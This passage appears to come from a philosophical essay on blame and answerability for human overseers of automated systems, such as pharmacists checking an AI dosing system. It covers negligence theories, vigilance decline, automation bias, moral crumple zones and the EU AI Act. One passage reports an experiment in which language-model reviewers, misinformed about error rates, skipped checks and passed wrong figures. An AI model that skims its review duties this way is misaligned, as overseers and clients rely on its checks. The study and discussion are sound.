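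Alexander and Ferzan's supporters can reply that it is unclear what it means to have a capacity one fails to use. Suppose a pharmacist catches 95 out of 100 wrong doses of a certain kind and misses this one. The philosopher George Sher would say that she could have caught it if she would catch it in an appropriate range of similar situations. But if the range includes only situations exactly like this one, she would always miss it. If one success in some imaginable situation is enough, almost everyone could have noticed almost anything.

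Clarke relies partly on people's past performance. This suits an overseer, whose employer may have years of records, but it can mislead if her abilities have recently declined. Levy objects more fundamentally that the pharmacist does not control whether her capacity to notice works on a given occasion. He therefore regards its success as chance, which he thinks cannot support a reasonable expectation.

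Levy's objection seems to prove too much, since nobody directly controls whether a word comes to mind, yet it is reasonable to expect fluent speakers to find common words. Similarly, the pharmacist's 95 per cent success rate makes it reasonable to expect her to catch the next error. It is harder to say whether it is fair to punish her for a miss when even her usual care was bound to let a few errors through. She may have met the standard in such a case, since a careful colleague would also miss some.

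Clarke replies to the regress argument mainly by rejecting its first step. He thinks a person can be blameworthy for a wrong done in ignorance even if she is not blameworthy for being ignorant. It is enough that her ignorance was substandard, given her abilities and circumstances. Fernando Rudy-Hiller, who also defends blame for negligence, doubts that a person's ignorance can be substandard in this way without her being blameworthy for it.

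### Whether the lapse belongs to the overseer

Joseph Raz, in *From Normativity to Responsibility* (2011), bases responsibility for negligence on failures of competence. Everyone has a range of things they can reliably do if they try, such as pouring a glass of water, and Raz calls this their domain of secure competence. If a person fails within it, the failure is one of her own capacity to act for reasons, unless something like a seizure disabled that capacity. She cannot treat it as something that merely happened to her without giving up her claim to be competent.

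This describes professional life well. A pharmacist who takes credit for the errors she catches can hardly disown the ones she misses. But Raz's claim is about responsibility, which he distinguishes from blameworthiness. A musician is responsible for a wrong note in a way she is not for a broken string, yet nobody thinks she deserves to suffer for the wrong note. Closing the retribution gap would require a further reason why the pharmacist's failure deserves punishment and not only regret or an apology.

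Sher tries to explain blame for lapses directly. In his example, Alessandra leaves the family dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school, expecting to be gone only a moment. She then spends hours sorting out misbehaviour and administrative bungling there, forgets the dog, and later finds it unconscious. She bore the dog no ill will and could not have predicted the delay. Sher still holds her responsible because she should have remembered, given her evidence and abilities, and because her own make-up, including her devotion to her children and anxiety about conflict, explains why she did not.

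Sher bases responsibility on a causal relation between the person and the wrong, which he calls origination. Choosing to do wrong is one form of it, and a lapse caused by a person's characteristic attitudes and habits of thought is another. He hopes that giving both the same basis will avoid King's charge that blame for negligence is ad hoc.

The traits do not have to be bad. A pharmacist might forget an order because she is the sort of person who drops everything to comfort an upset colleague. Levy objects that such a lapse comes from her but shows nothing about how much she cares for her patients. Angela Smith thinks a lapse can be blameworthy, but only if it reflects the person's judgements about what matters. These objections seem right about retributive blame, because Sher explains why the lapse is hers but not why she should deserve to suffer for a lapse that comes from a good trait.

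His supporters can appeal to the widespread intuition that Alessandra is to blame. Levy and Matthew Talbert suspect that people see the terrible outcome and wrongly infer that she did not care. But the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry cites experiments by Samuel Murray and colleagues (2019) in which people's judgements about forgetting depended mainly on whether the person had an adequate opportunity to remember. This suggests that ordinary judgement is closer to Hart's view than to the sceptics', though it does not establish whether ordinary judgement is correct.

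### Vigilance as control

Murray and Vargas, in *Vigilance and Control*, defend blame for unwitting lapses while keeping the idea that responsibility requires control. They interpret many such lapses as failures of vigilance. A vigilant person, in their sense, keeps her commitments accessible, so that she thinks of them when she needs to and can attend to other things meanwhile. Someone who promised to buy milk does not have to think about it all day, but it should occur to her as she passes the shop.

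They treat this as a valuable form of self-control, because nobody could carry out several plans at once without it. On this account, the forgetful father lacked conscious control of the bath while he was at the party, but he also failed to exercise a kind of control that does not consist of conscious choices. King's premise is then true only of conscious control, so it does not show that negligence involves no control.

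Whether an unwitting lapse deserves retributive blame depends largely on whether people can regulate their vigilance. If vigilance is merely a trait that varies from person to person, failing at it looks more like having a weak memory than doing wrong. In separate work, Murray argues that people can regulate it, and gives empirical evidence for a capacity to directly control how aware they are of what matters.

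The account fits an overseer better than it fits the father. People owe vigilance because they have a duty that requires it, and the pharmacist's main duty is to notice dangerous doses. She also knows when her shift begins and can arrange her work accordingly. The account fits less well if the job demands more vigilance than people can sustain, as research on monitoring suggests it often does. Murray himself argues in *The Place of the Trace* that some kinds of negligence cannot be explained without tracing, so even on this account, blame sometimes depends on an earlier failure.

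### Four pharmacists

Michael Moore and Heidi Hurd doubt that negligence is a single kind of fault. In *Punishing the Awkward, the Stupid, the Weak, and the Selfish* (2011), they examine the usual explanations of why it might be blameworthy. The negligent person may have failed to use her capacity to notice the risk. A defect of character may explain why she did not notice it, or she may have been at fault for acquiring or keeping that defect. She may have reasoned badly about what to do. Or she may have chosen to break a rule that required a particular precaution.

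Moore and Hurd think that each explanation can justify blame in some cases, but that none covers everything people call negligence. None of the explanations makes a person blameworthy merely for creating an unreasonable risk without noticing it. Selfishness may also show that someone is a bad person without showing that she acted culpably on this occasion. Moore and Hurd would therefore want to know more than that a lapse fell below the standard of care before blaming someone for it.

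Suppose four pharmacists each approve an overdose of the same drug. Each patient dies, and a proper check would have prevented the death.

- Ann is tired and wants to go home. She believes that, all things considered, she ought to open her last 40 orders, and she knows that one of them could be dangerous. She approves them all unopened.
- Bill opens every order but works at twice his usual pace to get a longer break. It does not occur to him that he might miss something, and he overlooks a figure.
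- Carol notices that she needs to ask the ward about the patient's kidneys. A colleague interrupts her with a question, and when she returns to her screen she forgets the call and approves the order.
- Dan reads the whole order with care and considers the patient's kidney function. He concludes that the dose is safe, though a competent colleague would have seen that it was too high.

The table shows when each pharmacist deserves blame according to the main views. Some entries are inferences, since none of these philosophers discusses the four cases.

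| View | Ann skips the checks | Bill rushes | Carol forgets | Dan misjudges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danaher | Yes | Only if his shortfall was severe | No | No |
| Zimmerman and Rosen | Yes | Only if his ignorance began with a knowing wrong | Only if her forgetting began with a knowing wrong | Only if his error began with a knowing wrong |
| Alexander and Ferzan | Yes | No, because he did not notice the risk | No | No |
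| Hart | Yes | Yes, if he could have taken more care | Yes, if she could have remembered | Yes, if he could have judged better |
| Raz | Yes | Responsible, but perhaps not to blame | Responsible, but perhaps not to blame | Responsible, if such doses are within his secure competence |
| Sher | Yes | Yes, if his own make-up explains the lapse | Yes, if her own make-up explains the lapse | Yes, if his own make-up explains the error |
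| Murray and Vargas | Yes | Probably | Yes, if she fell short of appropriate vigilance | Probably not, since he was attending to the right things |

Only Ann is to blame on every view. She knew about the risk, knew she should open the orders and was free to do so. Moore and Hurd can blame her too, because she chose to break a rule about a known precaution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* reports that Zimmerman denies that consequences add to blame, so he would think her no less blameworthy if all 40 doses had been safe.

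Even this agreement depends on details. If Ann had thought getting home mattered more than her duty, Rosen's argument might excuse her, while Alexander and Ferzan would still find her reckless. If Bill had realized hurrying made a fatal mistake more likely, he would be reckless too, and most of the disagreement about him would disappear. Carol and Dan are harder to blame because both were trying to do the job. Hart's view of them seems the most plausible, but it makes their blame depend on what they were able to do that day, which a hospital may be unable to establish.

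An institution that wants overseers who breach their duties to deserve retributive blame therefore has a reason to prescribe exact steps and explain the danger of omitting each one. Someone who then leaves out a step is more likely to be in Ann's position than in Bill's. Prescribing exact steps conflicts with the reason for wording duties broadly, which was to cover more types of harm. It also does little about cases like Carol's, since she knew exactly what she had to do.

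## Whether overseers can do what they are assigned

Hart would blame Carol for forgetting to call the ward only if she could have remembered. The same test applies to an oversight duty as a whole. A hospital can tell its pharmacists to catch every dangerous dose, but if nobody in their position could do that, they had no fair chance to comply and do not deserve blame for failing. The proposal therefore depends on how well people can check a machine that is nearly always right.

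### Watching for rare events

In 1943, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* describes the test he devised. People watched a blank clock face for two hours while a pointer moved round it in equal steps, and they had to respond whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent within half an hour and then declined more slowly.

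Psychologists call this sustained attention "vigilance", using the word more narrowly than Murray and Vargas do. According to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*, even highly motivated people found it difficult to stay attentive for that long without making mistakes. So if an overseer misses something late in a long shift, that is weak evidence that she did not care. But Mackworth also found that people did better with shorter sessions, breaks and feedback, all of which employers usually control.

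A pharmacist who opens each order is busier than someone watching a clock, so the result may not fully apply to her. But her task is harder in one respect, because the errors she must catch are rarer, and people tend to miss rare things more often. Suppose the system wrongly clears one order in 10,000, and 200 pharmacists share the group's 10 million orders. Each pharmacist then checks 50,000 orders a year and comes across only five dangerous doses. Three laboratories whose results *The vigilance decrement* compares used about 30 signals an hour.

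### Deferring to the machine

Even an attentive overseer can accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, a tendency called automation bias. A pharmacist with this bias can overlook a problem because the system raised no alert, or follow the system's advice even though the patient's chart contradicts it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. A hospital would create the same obstacle of extra effort if its software let pharmacists approve an order with one click but made them write a paragraph to refuse it.

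Wrong answers from AI systems can mislead even experts, though the evidence is mixed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to make judgments in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies that gave experts a task from their real work found much weaker evidence of the bias, and these included all four studies that found none.

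The survey suggests that many participants deferred to the machine because they had no incentive to check it. If so, professionals may be better overseers than many experiments imply, and a professional who defers without checking has less of an excuse. But the survey covers only a few studies, and an incentive to check doesn't help an overseer who has only two seconds to check each order.

Overseers' beliefs about a machine's error rate may also affect how carefully they check its work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models reviewed drafts, 30 per cent of which were defective. One group was given the correct rate and the other was told 3 per cent. In the misinformed group, 29 of 40 reviews involved no lookup, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 per cent of cases. In the informed group, every review involved a lookup and no wrong figure reached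 the client. The result shows how a false error rate can give a reviewer a reason to check less, though it is not evidence about human attention. If a hospital told its pharmacists that the system was ten times safer than it was, it would share the blame for their relaxed checks.

Helping people judge better is also difficult. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which presents two studies of people overseeing an AI system that is usually but not always right, calls it "non-trivial" to give them meaningful assistance. These findings show that overseers often rely on machines too much. But to judge whether the pharmacist's duty was feasible, we would need to know what share of errors a diligent pharmacist would catch on an ordinary shift, and the findings do not establish that.

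### Supervisors who absorb the blame

People may blame an overseer even when she could not feasibly have fulfilled her duty. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that this happens regularly in automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little control over a system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

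One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the operators had acted on false information and managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters.

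Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

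Elish points out that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly so long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has still worked as certified, so only the pilot can have failed. An oversight duty can have the same effect. If a hospital's safety case assumes that a pharmacist will catch every error the system makes, every death from a wrong dose will look like the pharmacist's failure.

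Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation machine called the Therac-25 to give several patients massive overdoses while its display showed technicians that it had delivered no dose. The public blamed the manufacturer. Elish suggests this was partly because the technicians had no way to know about the malfunction, and partly because months of investigation had already found the fault before the accidents became widely known.

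Elish's cases show that the public, and sometimes official investigators, can focus on the nearest person's mistakes without asking what that person was able to know or do. The proposal to assign duties makes this more likely, because it names that person in advance. Her cases don't show that overseers are usually innocent, because she writes about how people perceive blame and accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse.

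### Green's case against oversight policies

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such policies can do harm even before anything goes wrong. He examined 41 policy documents. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, others stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human input. He finds little evidence that any of these approaches protects people.

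Some overseers defer too much. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Others intervene in the wrong cases. American judges often overrule an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, which has left more people in jail before trial. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust the output more even when it is wrong. Green thinks the task itself is the problem, since governments adopt algorithms because they predict better than people and then ask people to check the predictions.

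Green's second complaint is that oversight policies legitimise flawed systems. If officials believe a human will catch the errors, they have less reason to ask whether the system is good enough to use. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score serves no purpose unless it can change decisions, and if it can, it needs to be accurate and fair in its own right.

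The promise of oversight also shifts blame onto subordinates. After a facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. According to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Because the chief and the software companies chose to put the system into use, Green holds them more responsible than the officers.

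The example supports Green's complaint about scapegoats better than his claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. He says the match was clearly incorrect and the officers could have investigated more thoroughly. If so, they were at fault for not doing a duty they could have done, and the chief was also at fault for giving them a system that was nearly always wrong.

Green's evidence is also mostly about whether human oversight improves decisions overall, not whether a particular overseer could have taken a particular step. Judges may overrule algorithms badly on average even though each is able to read the file. Green also cites a study of child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and he leaves open how well human oversight could work at best. His evidence gives institutions a strong reason not to assume that oversight works, but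 it doesn't excuse every overseer who fails.

### Awareness of bias as a legal duty

Article 14 of the EU AI Act acknowledges part of this problem by requiring providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that it will do much if providers treat it as a mere notification requirement. A warning in the manual that pharmacists may trust the system too much would not give them more time to check it.

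The Act also assigns this duty to the provider, which controls only some of the causes of automation bias. The provider can change the interface and the instructions. The deployer controls workload, training and the working environment, which also affect the bias, but its duties under Article 26 do not mention it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the two articles together, so that deployers must also address the causes they control. Otherwise, a software company could blame the hospital's staffing for a pharmacist's deference to the system, and the hospital could reply that the law made the company responsible for preventing automation bias.

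Automation bias is also difficult to prove. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single decision will rarely reveal it, because psychologists usually need many decisions to detect a bias. They expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of oversight, for example by checking the time stamps of decisions for signs of inattention. The same difficulty affects blame. If a pharmacist approved one lethal dose, neither she nor her employer can usually prove whether automation bias or carelessness led her to do it.

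Pressure to avoid the bias may also cause the opposite error. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that overseers may learn to reject good output. A pharmacist who expects blame only for approving bad doses has a reason to refuse any order that looks unusual, and a patient may then wait hours for a drug he needs.

### Does an impossible duty guarantee a breach?

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's Digest, the lawyer Htin makes the stronger objection that a regulator who mandates a task people cannot reliably perform is in effect mandating a breach. He argues that the overseer then bears the liability for defects in the system.

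Whether this is right depends on what the duty requires. A pharmacist whose duty is to catch every dangerous dose will eventually breach it. But if her duty is to take reasonable care in checking, she can miss a dangerous dose without breaching it. Negligence law normally imposes the second kind of duty, so strictly speaking it does not require anyone to do the impossible.

Htin's objection still matters in practice. He notes that when nobody can say what a reasonable operator should have done, courts tend to infer from the accident that someone failed to take a precaution. A duty to take care then becomes a duty to succeed. Specifying the steps helps prevent this, since a pharmacist can show that she took them, but the steps must be possible in the time available.

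The problem is worse when a machine detects what people cannot. Htin imagines an AI tool that finds tumours from image patterns invisible to the human eye. A doctor could not verify the result by looking at the image for longer. She might order a biopsy, but if no independent test exists, her signature adds nothing to the tool's result, and she should not be blamed for failing to correct it.

### The duty to equip the overseer

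Defenders of the proposal can reply that when a duty is impossible, the fault shifts to whoever assigned it, because anyone who relies on an overseer has a duty to make her job possible. She needs enough time and training, an interface that shows her the relevant facts, and the authority to stop the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* likewise treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second.

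Suppose the hospital group employs four pharmacists to check its 10 million orders, and each spends 1,600 hours a year on this. They would have about 2.3 seconds for each order. With 200 pharmacists, they would have just under two minutes. The managers who set the budget, not the pharmacists, decide how many are employed.

Htin uses a test from American negligence law, the Learned Hand formula, to decide which precautions are reasonable. A party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its gravity. Suppose the system clears 1,000 dangerous doses a year, and one in ten would kill the patient if nobody stopped it. Four hurried pharmacists catch almost none, but 200 with enough time would catch 800 and so prevent about 80 deaths. If each of the 196 extra pharmacists costs €100,000 a year, the hospital would pay about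 €245,000 for each death prevented. On almost any estimate of what a life is worth, the hospital would be negligent if it neither hired them nor found a cheaper way to make the system as safe.

Overseers may need more than time. Htin proposes that deployers build in friction, for instance by making a judge record her own reasoning before she sees an algorithm's risk score. A hospital could have pharmacists work out the dose for some orders before showing them the system's figure. He also wants overseers to practise on failures, so the hospital would train its pharmacists on cases where the system gets the dose wrong as well as on how to use it when it works.

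For AI agents, whoever assigns oversight may have to change the job itself. Baum and colleagues draw on research into supervisory control, which divides a supervisor's work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the results. People find monitoring the hardest of these to do well over time, so Baum and colleagues shift much of the work to the stages before and after the agent acts. If an institution could have done this but instead made someone watch a stream of actions all day, it chose the least feasible form of the duty.

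Placing the fault with the manager rather than the pharmacist may even strengthen the case for retributive blame. A pharmacist who misses a figure usually doesn't realize it, but a manager who reads a warning that her staff cannot keep up and leaves the quota in place is consciously taking a risk with patients' lives. If the risk is unjustified, she is reckless, and she would deserve blame on nearly all the views that disagree about Bill and Carol.

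### When the second duty is breached

When an overseer can't do the job, the person who assigned it isn't always at fault. An assigner breaches the duty to equip an overseer if he could have known that the job was not feasible, had the power to change it or to keep the system out of use, and had no good reason not to. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that attention declines during long watches, so a manager who schedules four hours of continuous checking has little excuse for not expecting the overseer to miss things.

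It is often harder to establish what someone had the power to do than what they knew. Suppose the pharmacy manager asks for more staff, and the finance director refuses because the board has fixed the budget. The manager did what he could by asking, and the director may have done what he could by passing on the request. If the board members then rely on a reassuring summary from the software company, each person can use someone else as an excuse, and the second duty has only moved the problem higher up the organization.

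Managers are also overseers of a kind. They learn how the pharmacists are coping from reports and dashboards, and they too can become used to good news. If 99.9 per cent of orders go through without a complaint, a manager may conclude that the checks work when nobody is checking. He too must have had a fair chance to comply before he can be blamed, which means that someone must have given him the information he needed.

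This regress is less serious than it looks, because decisions higher up are of a different kind. The pharmacist has seconds to notice one figure among thousands, while a board has months to decide whether to buy a system and can ask for evidence that people can oversee it. The board can also decide not to use the system, which the pharmacist cannot. The search for fault can therefore usually stop at the people with the authority to decide whether the system is used.

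The board may be right to use the system if fewer patients die with it, even with imperfect checks, than died when pharmacists worked without it. But because no affordable amount of staffing would make the checks reliable, the hospital should not tell the pharmacist, or the public, that she is the safeguard against the system's errors. It could give her a smaller duty that she can fulfil, such as checking the riskiest 5 per cent of orders, and accept that nobody will check the rest.

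An infeasible workload also doesn't excuse everything the overseer does. Someone with 2.3 seconds for each order cannot check them all, but she can report this. If she signs each order as checked, she misleads everyone who relies on her signature. How much blame she deserves depends on whether she could safely have spoken up. Elish notes that the operators at Three Mile Island may not have felt able to raise concerns, because their managers regarded safety rules as empty bureaucracy.

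### Evidence that a duty was feasible

The most direct evidence would be how many errors diligent reviewers catch under the same conditions as the overseer. A hospital could insert known errors into the ordinary flow of orders, block them from reaching patients, and count how many its pharmacists catch. The test should also include well-motivated reviewers working with the pharmacists' usual interface, workload and shift length. If these reviewers catch errors that the regular staff miss, the staff were probably slack, but if both groups miss them, the duty was probably not feasible.

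Suppose diligent pharmacists catch 80 per cent of the inserted errors. Missing one dangerous dose then doesn't show that a pharmacist was careless, since diligent colleagues miss one in five. But if she is tested on 50 errors, we would expect a diligent pharmacist to catch about 40, and only rarely fewer than 34. If she catches only 20, either she was not checking properly or something else made her less able than her colleagues. A record of many decisions can therefore support a charge of negligence when a single missed error, even one that led to a death, cannot.

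Such tests have to be realistic. *Counting the Bandages* warns that inserted errors can lead to overestimates of how many errors reviewers catch. They may be easier to spot than natural ones, and inserting many of them makes errors more common than in practice. If natural errors occur once in 10,000 orders and the hospital inserts one in every 1,000, each pharmacist would need about a year to encounter 50 inserted errors, and errors would still be about ten times as common as usual.

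The hospital also needs evidence for what it tells overseers about the system. By the rule of thumb in *Counting the Bandages*, an auditor who checks n cases and finds no errors can be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 3/n. A hospital that tells its pharmacists that the system errs less than once in 10,000 orders should therefore have audited about 30,000 orders and found no mistakes.

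Green would require government agencies to run experiments before adopting an algorithm, first with ordinary people and then with the practitioners who will use it, and to keep monitoring the results afterwards. Laux and Ruschemeier think that testing each oversight scheme for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but doubt that EU lawmakers would require something so costly for every high-risk system.

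If nobody ran such a test before a patient died, it may be impossible to tell whether the pharmacist neglected a duty she could have carried out or was given one she couldn't. It seems fair to count that uncertainty against the hospital, because it assigned the duty and was the only party that could have tested whether she could do it. The exception is a step so simple that it needs no test, such as opening an order, as long as the hospital left her time to do it.

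## What remains when every duty was discharged

Even diligent overseers miss some errors, so a hospital whose staff all do their duty will still harm some patients. The share of harm that involves no negligence depends on how well a diligent check catches errors.

### How much of the harm a breach explains

Suppose again that the pharmacy system clears 1,000 harmful orders among its 10 million a year. A diligent check catches 95 per cent of these harmful orders, but the pharmacists breach their duty by approving 2 per cent of all orders without checking them.

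If errors are equally common in the orders the pharmacists skip, they check 980 of the harmful orders and miss 49. The other 20 reach patients unchecked, for a total of 69. Checking would have caught 19 of those 20, so the breaches account for 19 of the 69 harmful orders that reach patients, or about 28 per cent.

A catch rate of 95 per cent may be optimistic. The table shows what happens if diligent checks catch fewer errors and the pharmacists still skip 2 per cent of orders.

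| Errors a diligent check catches | Missed despite a check | Unchecked | Total reaching patients | Unchecked errors that a check would have caught | Share due to breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 49 | 20 | 69 | 19 | 28% |
| 80% | 196 | 20 | 216 | 16 | 7% |
| 40% | 588 | 20 | 608 | 8 | 1% |

Weaker checks reduce the share of harm due to breaches in two ways. More errors get past the pharmacists who do check, and a check would have caught fewer of the unchecked errors. If a diligent check catches a proportion d of errors, and a proportion b of orders go unchecked, breaches account for bd / (1 − d + bd) of the errors that reach patients. Even if nobody checked anything (b = 1), this share would only equal d. So if the best feasible check catches 40 per cent of errors, negligent checking can never account for more than 40 per cent of the harm, and in a reasonably conscientious hospital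 it will account for far less.

A better system would not change these proportions. If it made a tenth as many errors and the pharmacists checked as well as before, about seven errors would reach patients each year instead of 69, but breaches would still account for 28 per cent of them.

The calculation covers only the pharmacists. Some of the errors they missed despite checking may be the fault of a software company that skipped a test or a manager who ignored a warning. Suppose instead that everyone fulfilled their duties. With checks that catch 95 per cent of errors, 50 would still reach patients each year. If one in ten is fatal, as in the earlier staffing example, five patients would die each year.

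### An accident with nothing missing

Perhaps these five deaths are just accidents, and nothing is missing if nobody takes the blame for them. The philosopher Peter Königs defended a view like this in 2022. Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, quotes him as accepting that responsibility gaps may occur but saying "we need not be too concerned about them".

Königs thinks a gap can plausibly arise only when nobody's carelessness or malice caused the harm. A manufacturer, programmer or operator whose negligence led to harm is clearly to blame, however autonomous the machine was. This helps answer what he considers the most compelling worry about gaps, that people will stop trying to prevent harm if nobody is responsible for it. The hospital's staff still have a reason to take care, because they will be to blame if they don't.

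Champagne replies that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as an event that bothered nobody would not be a calamity. Königs anticipated this, and would say that there are no gaps if the word "gap" implies a problem. That answer seems sufficient, because we cannot settle whether someone ought to be to blame for the five deaths by defining a word.

Champagne also argues that nobody can foresee and limit what a truly autonomous machine does. Another philosopher, Huzeyfe Demirtas, compared a soldier who deploys an AI system with one who shoots an arrow into a war zone after taking all reasonable precautions. Champagne prefers a comparison with the cartoon revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are cowboys who decide where to go, and he doubts that we would give police officers such a gun.

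But whether they should have it surely depends on how often the bullets hit bystanders. The hospital cannot foresee which dose its system will get wrong, but it knows roughly how many patients will receive a wrong dose. It can also limit that number, for instance by not using the system for the most dangerous drugs.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, explain how to decide whether such a number is acceptable. They use the term "tolerance level" for how reliable a system has to be. Setting it means weighing what a more reliable system would cost, how valuable it is to have the system, how much harm its failures do, and who suffers that harm.

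The first example is a bridge designed for vehicles of up to five tons. If it collapses under a seven-ton truck, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and the official who inspected the bridge probably is too. But if it collapses after the kind of rain expected once in 300 years, the deaths may be nobody's fault, because the money for a stronger bridge would have done more good elsewhere.

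With some products, a single failure isn't enough to tell whether anything went wrong. Simpson and Müller discuss the malaria drug Mefloquine, which makes some patients hallucinate. If the standard allows this in at most one patient in 1,000, nobody can tell from one hallucinating patient whether the drug meets it. They hold that if the drug does meet the standard, the company is not to blame for the patient's suffering but is still responsible for it, because it knowingly sells something that can cause serious harm. They call this a "blameworthiness gap" and think that autonomous weapons will create one too.

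Suppose a regulator allows one harmful error to reach patients for every 100,000 orders, or 100 a year for this hospital group. The group meets that standard with 50 errors. If its checks caught only 40 per cent of errors, about 600 would reach patients even with perfect diligence, and someone would be at fault for using the system or for licensing it. The family of one dead patient could not tell whether the group had let through 50 errors or 600.

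The hospital with 69 errors is also within the tolerance level, but that does not make the pharmacists who skipped their checks any less to blame. The level itself may also be too lax. Simpson and Müller find it plausible that if an engineer meets a legal standard that is weaker than morality requires, and has a good excuse for not knowing that it is too weak, the public is responsible for the resulting deaths.

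So it seems right, as far as blame goes, to call the five deaths accidents. But they differ from deaths by lightning because people built the system, used it and checked its orders, and the families can reasonably expect to hear from those people.

### Answerable without being to blame

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that someone can be morally responsible for a harm without being at fault for it. He has in mind answerability, which means that others can intelligibly ask a person to justify what she did, and may have a right to her answer. He calls it "strict" when it requires no fault. In his view, two conditions are together enough to make a person answerable for a harm:

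- **Causation:** she caused the harm or contributed to causing it.
- **Obligation:** she already had a duty to guard against harm of that type.

Kiener illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over and kills a child. The driver was not negligent and could not have foreseen the accident, but he caused the death and, like every driver, had a duty to guard against hitting people. So he owes the child's parents an answer. He should acknowledge his part in what happened, explain how he drove and assure them that he took care. If everyone already knows he was not at fault, a short answer is enough, but Kiener thinks the parents are still entitled to hear it from him.

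A pharmacist who checks an order diligently but misses a lethal dose still owes the family an answer, because she contributed to the death by approving the order and her job was to guard against deaths of this type. Baum and colleagues rely on the same idea when they say that blameless overseers of AI agents owe an explanation. This obligation differs from strict liability in law, because proof that she took care protects the pharmacist from blame.

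Kiener draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that when someone fails to act on a reason, it becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who had reason to take the children to the beach today, but didn't, has reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologise. Kiener argues that the driver's duty to protect pedestrians likewise gives him reason to do the next best thing after the accident, which includes answering to the victim's parents. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would show them disrespect and so harm them further.

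Gardner's idea does not obviously apply here, because the driver did everything his duty required. Kiener replies that a mismatch remains between the purpose of the driver's precautions and what happened. He admits that this argument is not conclusive and offers strict answerability only as the best explanation of what the driver owes.

The parents have a special claim on the driver. Kiener can explain this, since only the driver caused a harm that he was supposed to prevent. A rival explanation is that everyone should treat bereaved people with respect, but that duty also applies to a passer-by who saw the accident, and he does not have to justify how he spent the morning.

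Kiener (2025), in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, presents the case as a paradox of three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true. He thinks strict answerability resolves it best.

Other philosophers, including David Shoemaker, deny that the driver is answerable at all. Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. In his view, a harm reflects a person's judgement if she still endorses her reason for acting as she did, or if it makes sense for her to look back at how she decided and change something. The lorry driver had no reason for hitting a child and has nothing to change in how he decided, so the death does not reflect his judgement.

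Shoemaker's test might excuse the diligent pharmacist too, but seems less likely to excuse the hospital's managers. They see all 50 errors, and it makes sense for them to look for a pattern and change how the checks work, even if they had no duty to do so earlier. So even on his view, someone at the hospital may have to answer for the errors as a group.

Kiener replies to critics who think that strict answerability isn't real moral responsibility, or that blame is still missing. He argues that a responsibility gap requires both an absence of responsibility and a need for it. Nobody sees a responsibility gap in the movements of the planets, for example, although nobody is responsible for them. Once people reliably answer for the harms they cause, he argues, there may be no remaining need for blame, and anyone who believes in a gap has to explain what the need is. He still allows blame where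 an investigation reveals a fault.

Many people can be answerable for the same death, which creates a practical difficulty. Kiener's list for a self-driving car includes engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers, safety consultants and users. Even a small contribution makes someone answerable, though their duty to answer may be weaker. People whose mistakes played no part in the harm are not answerable. For example, an engineer who set a back-up alarm wrongly does not have to answer for an overdose if nothing triggered the alarm.

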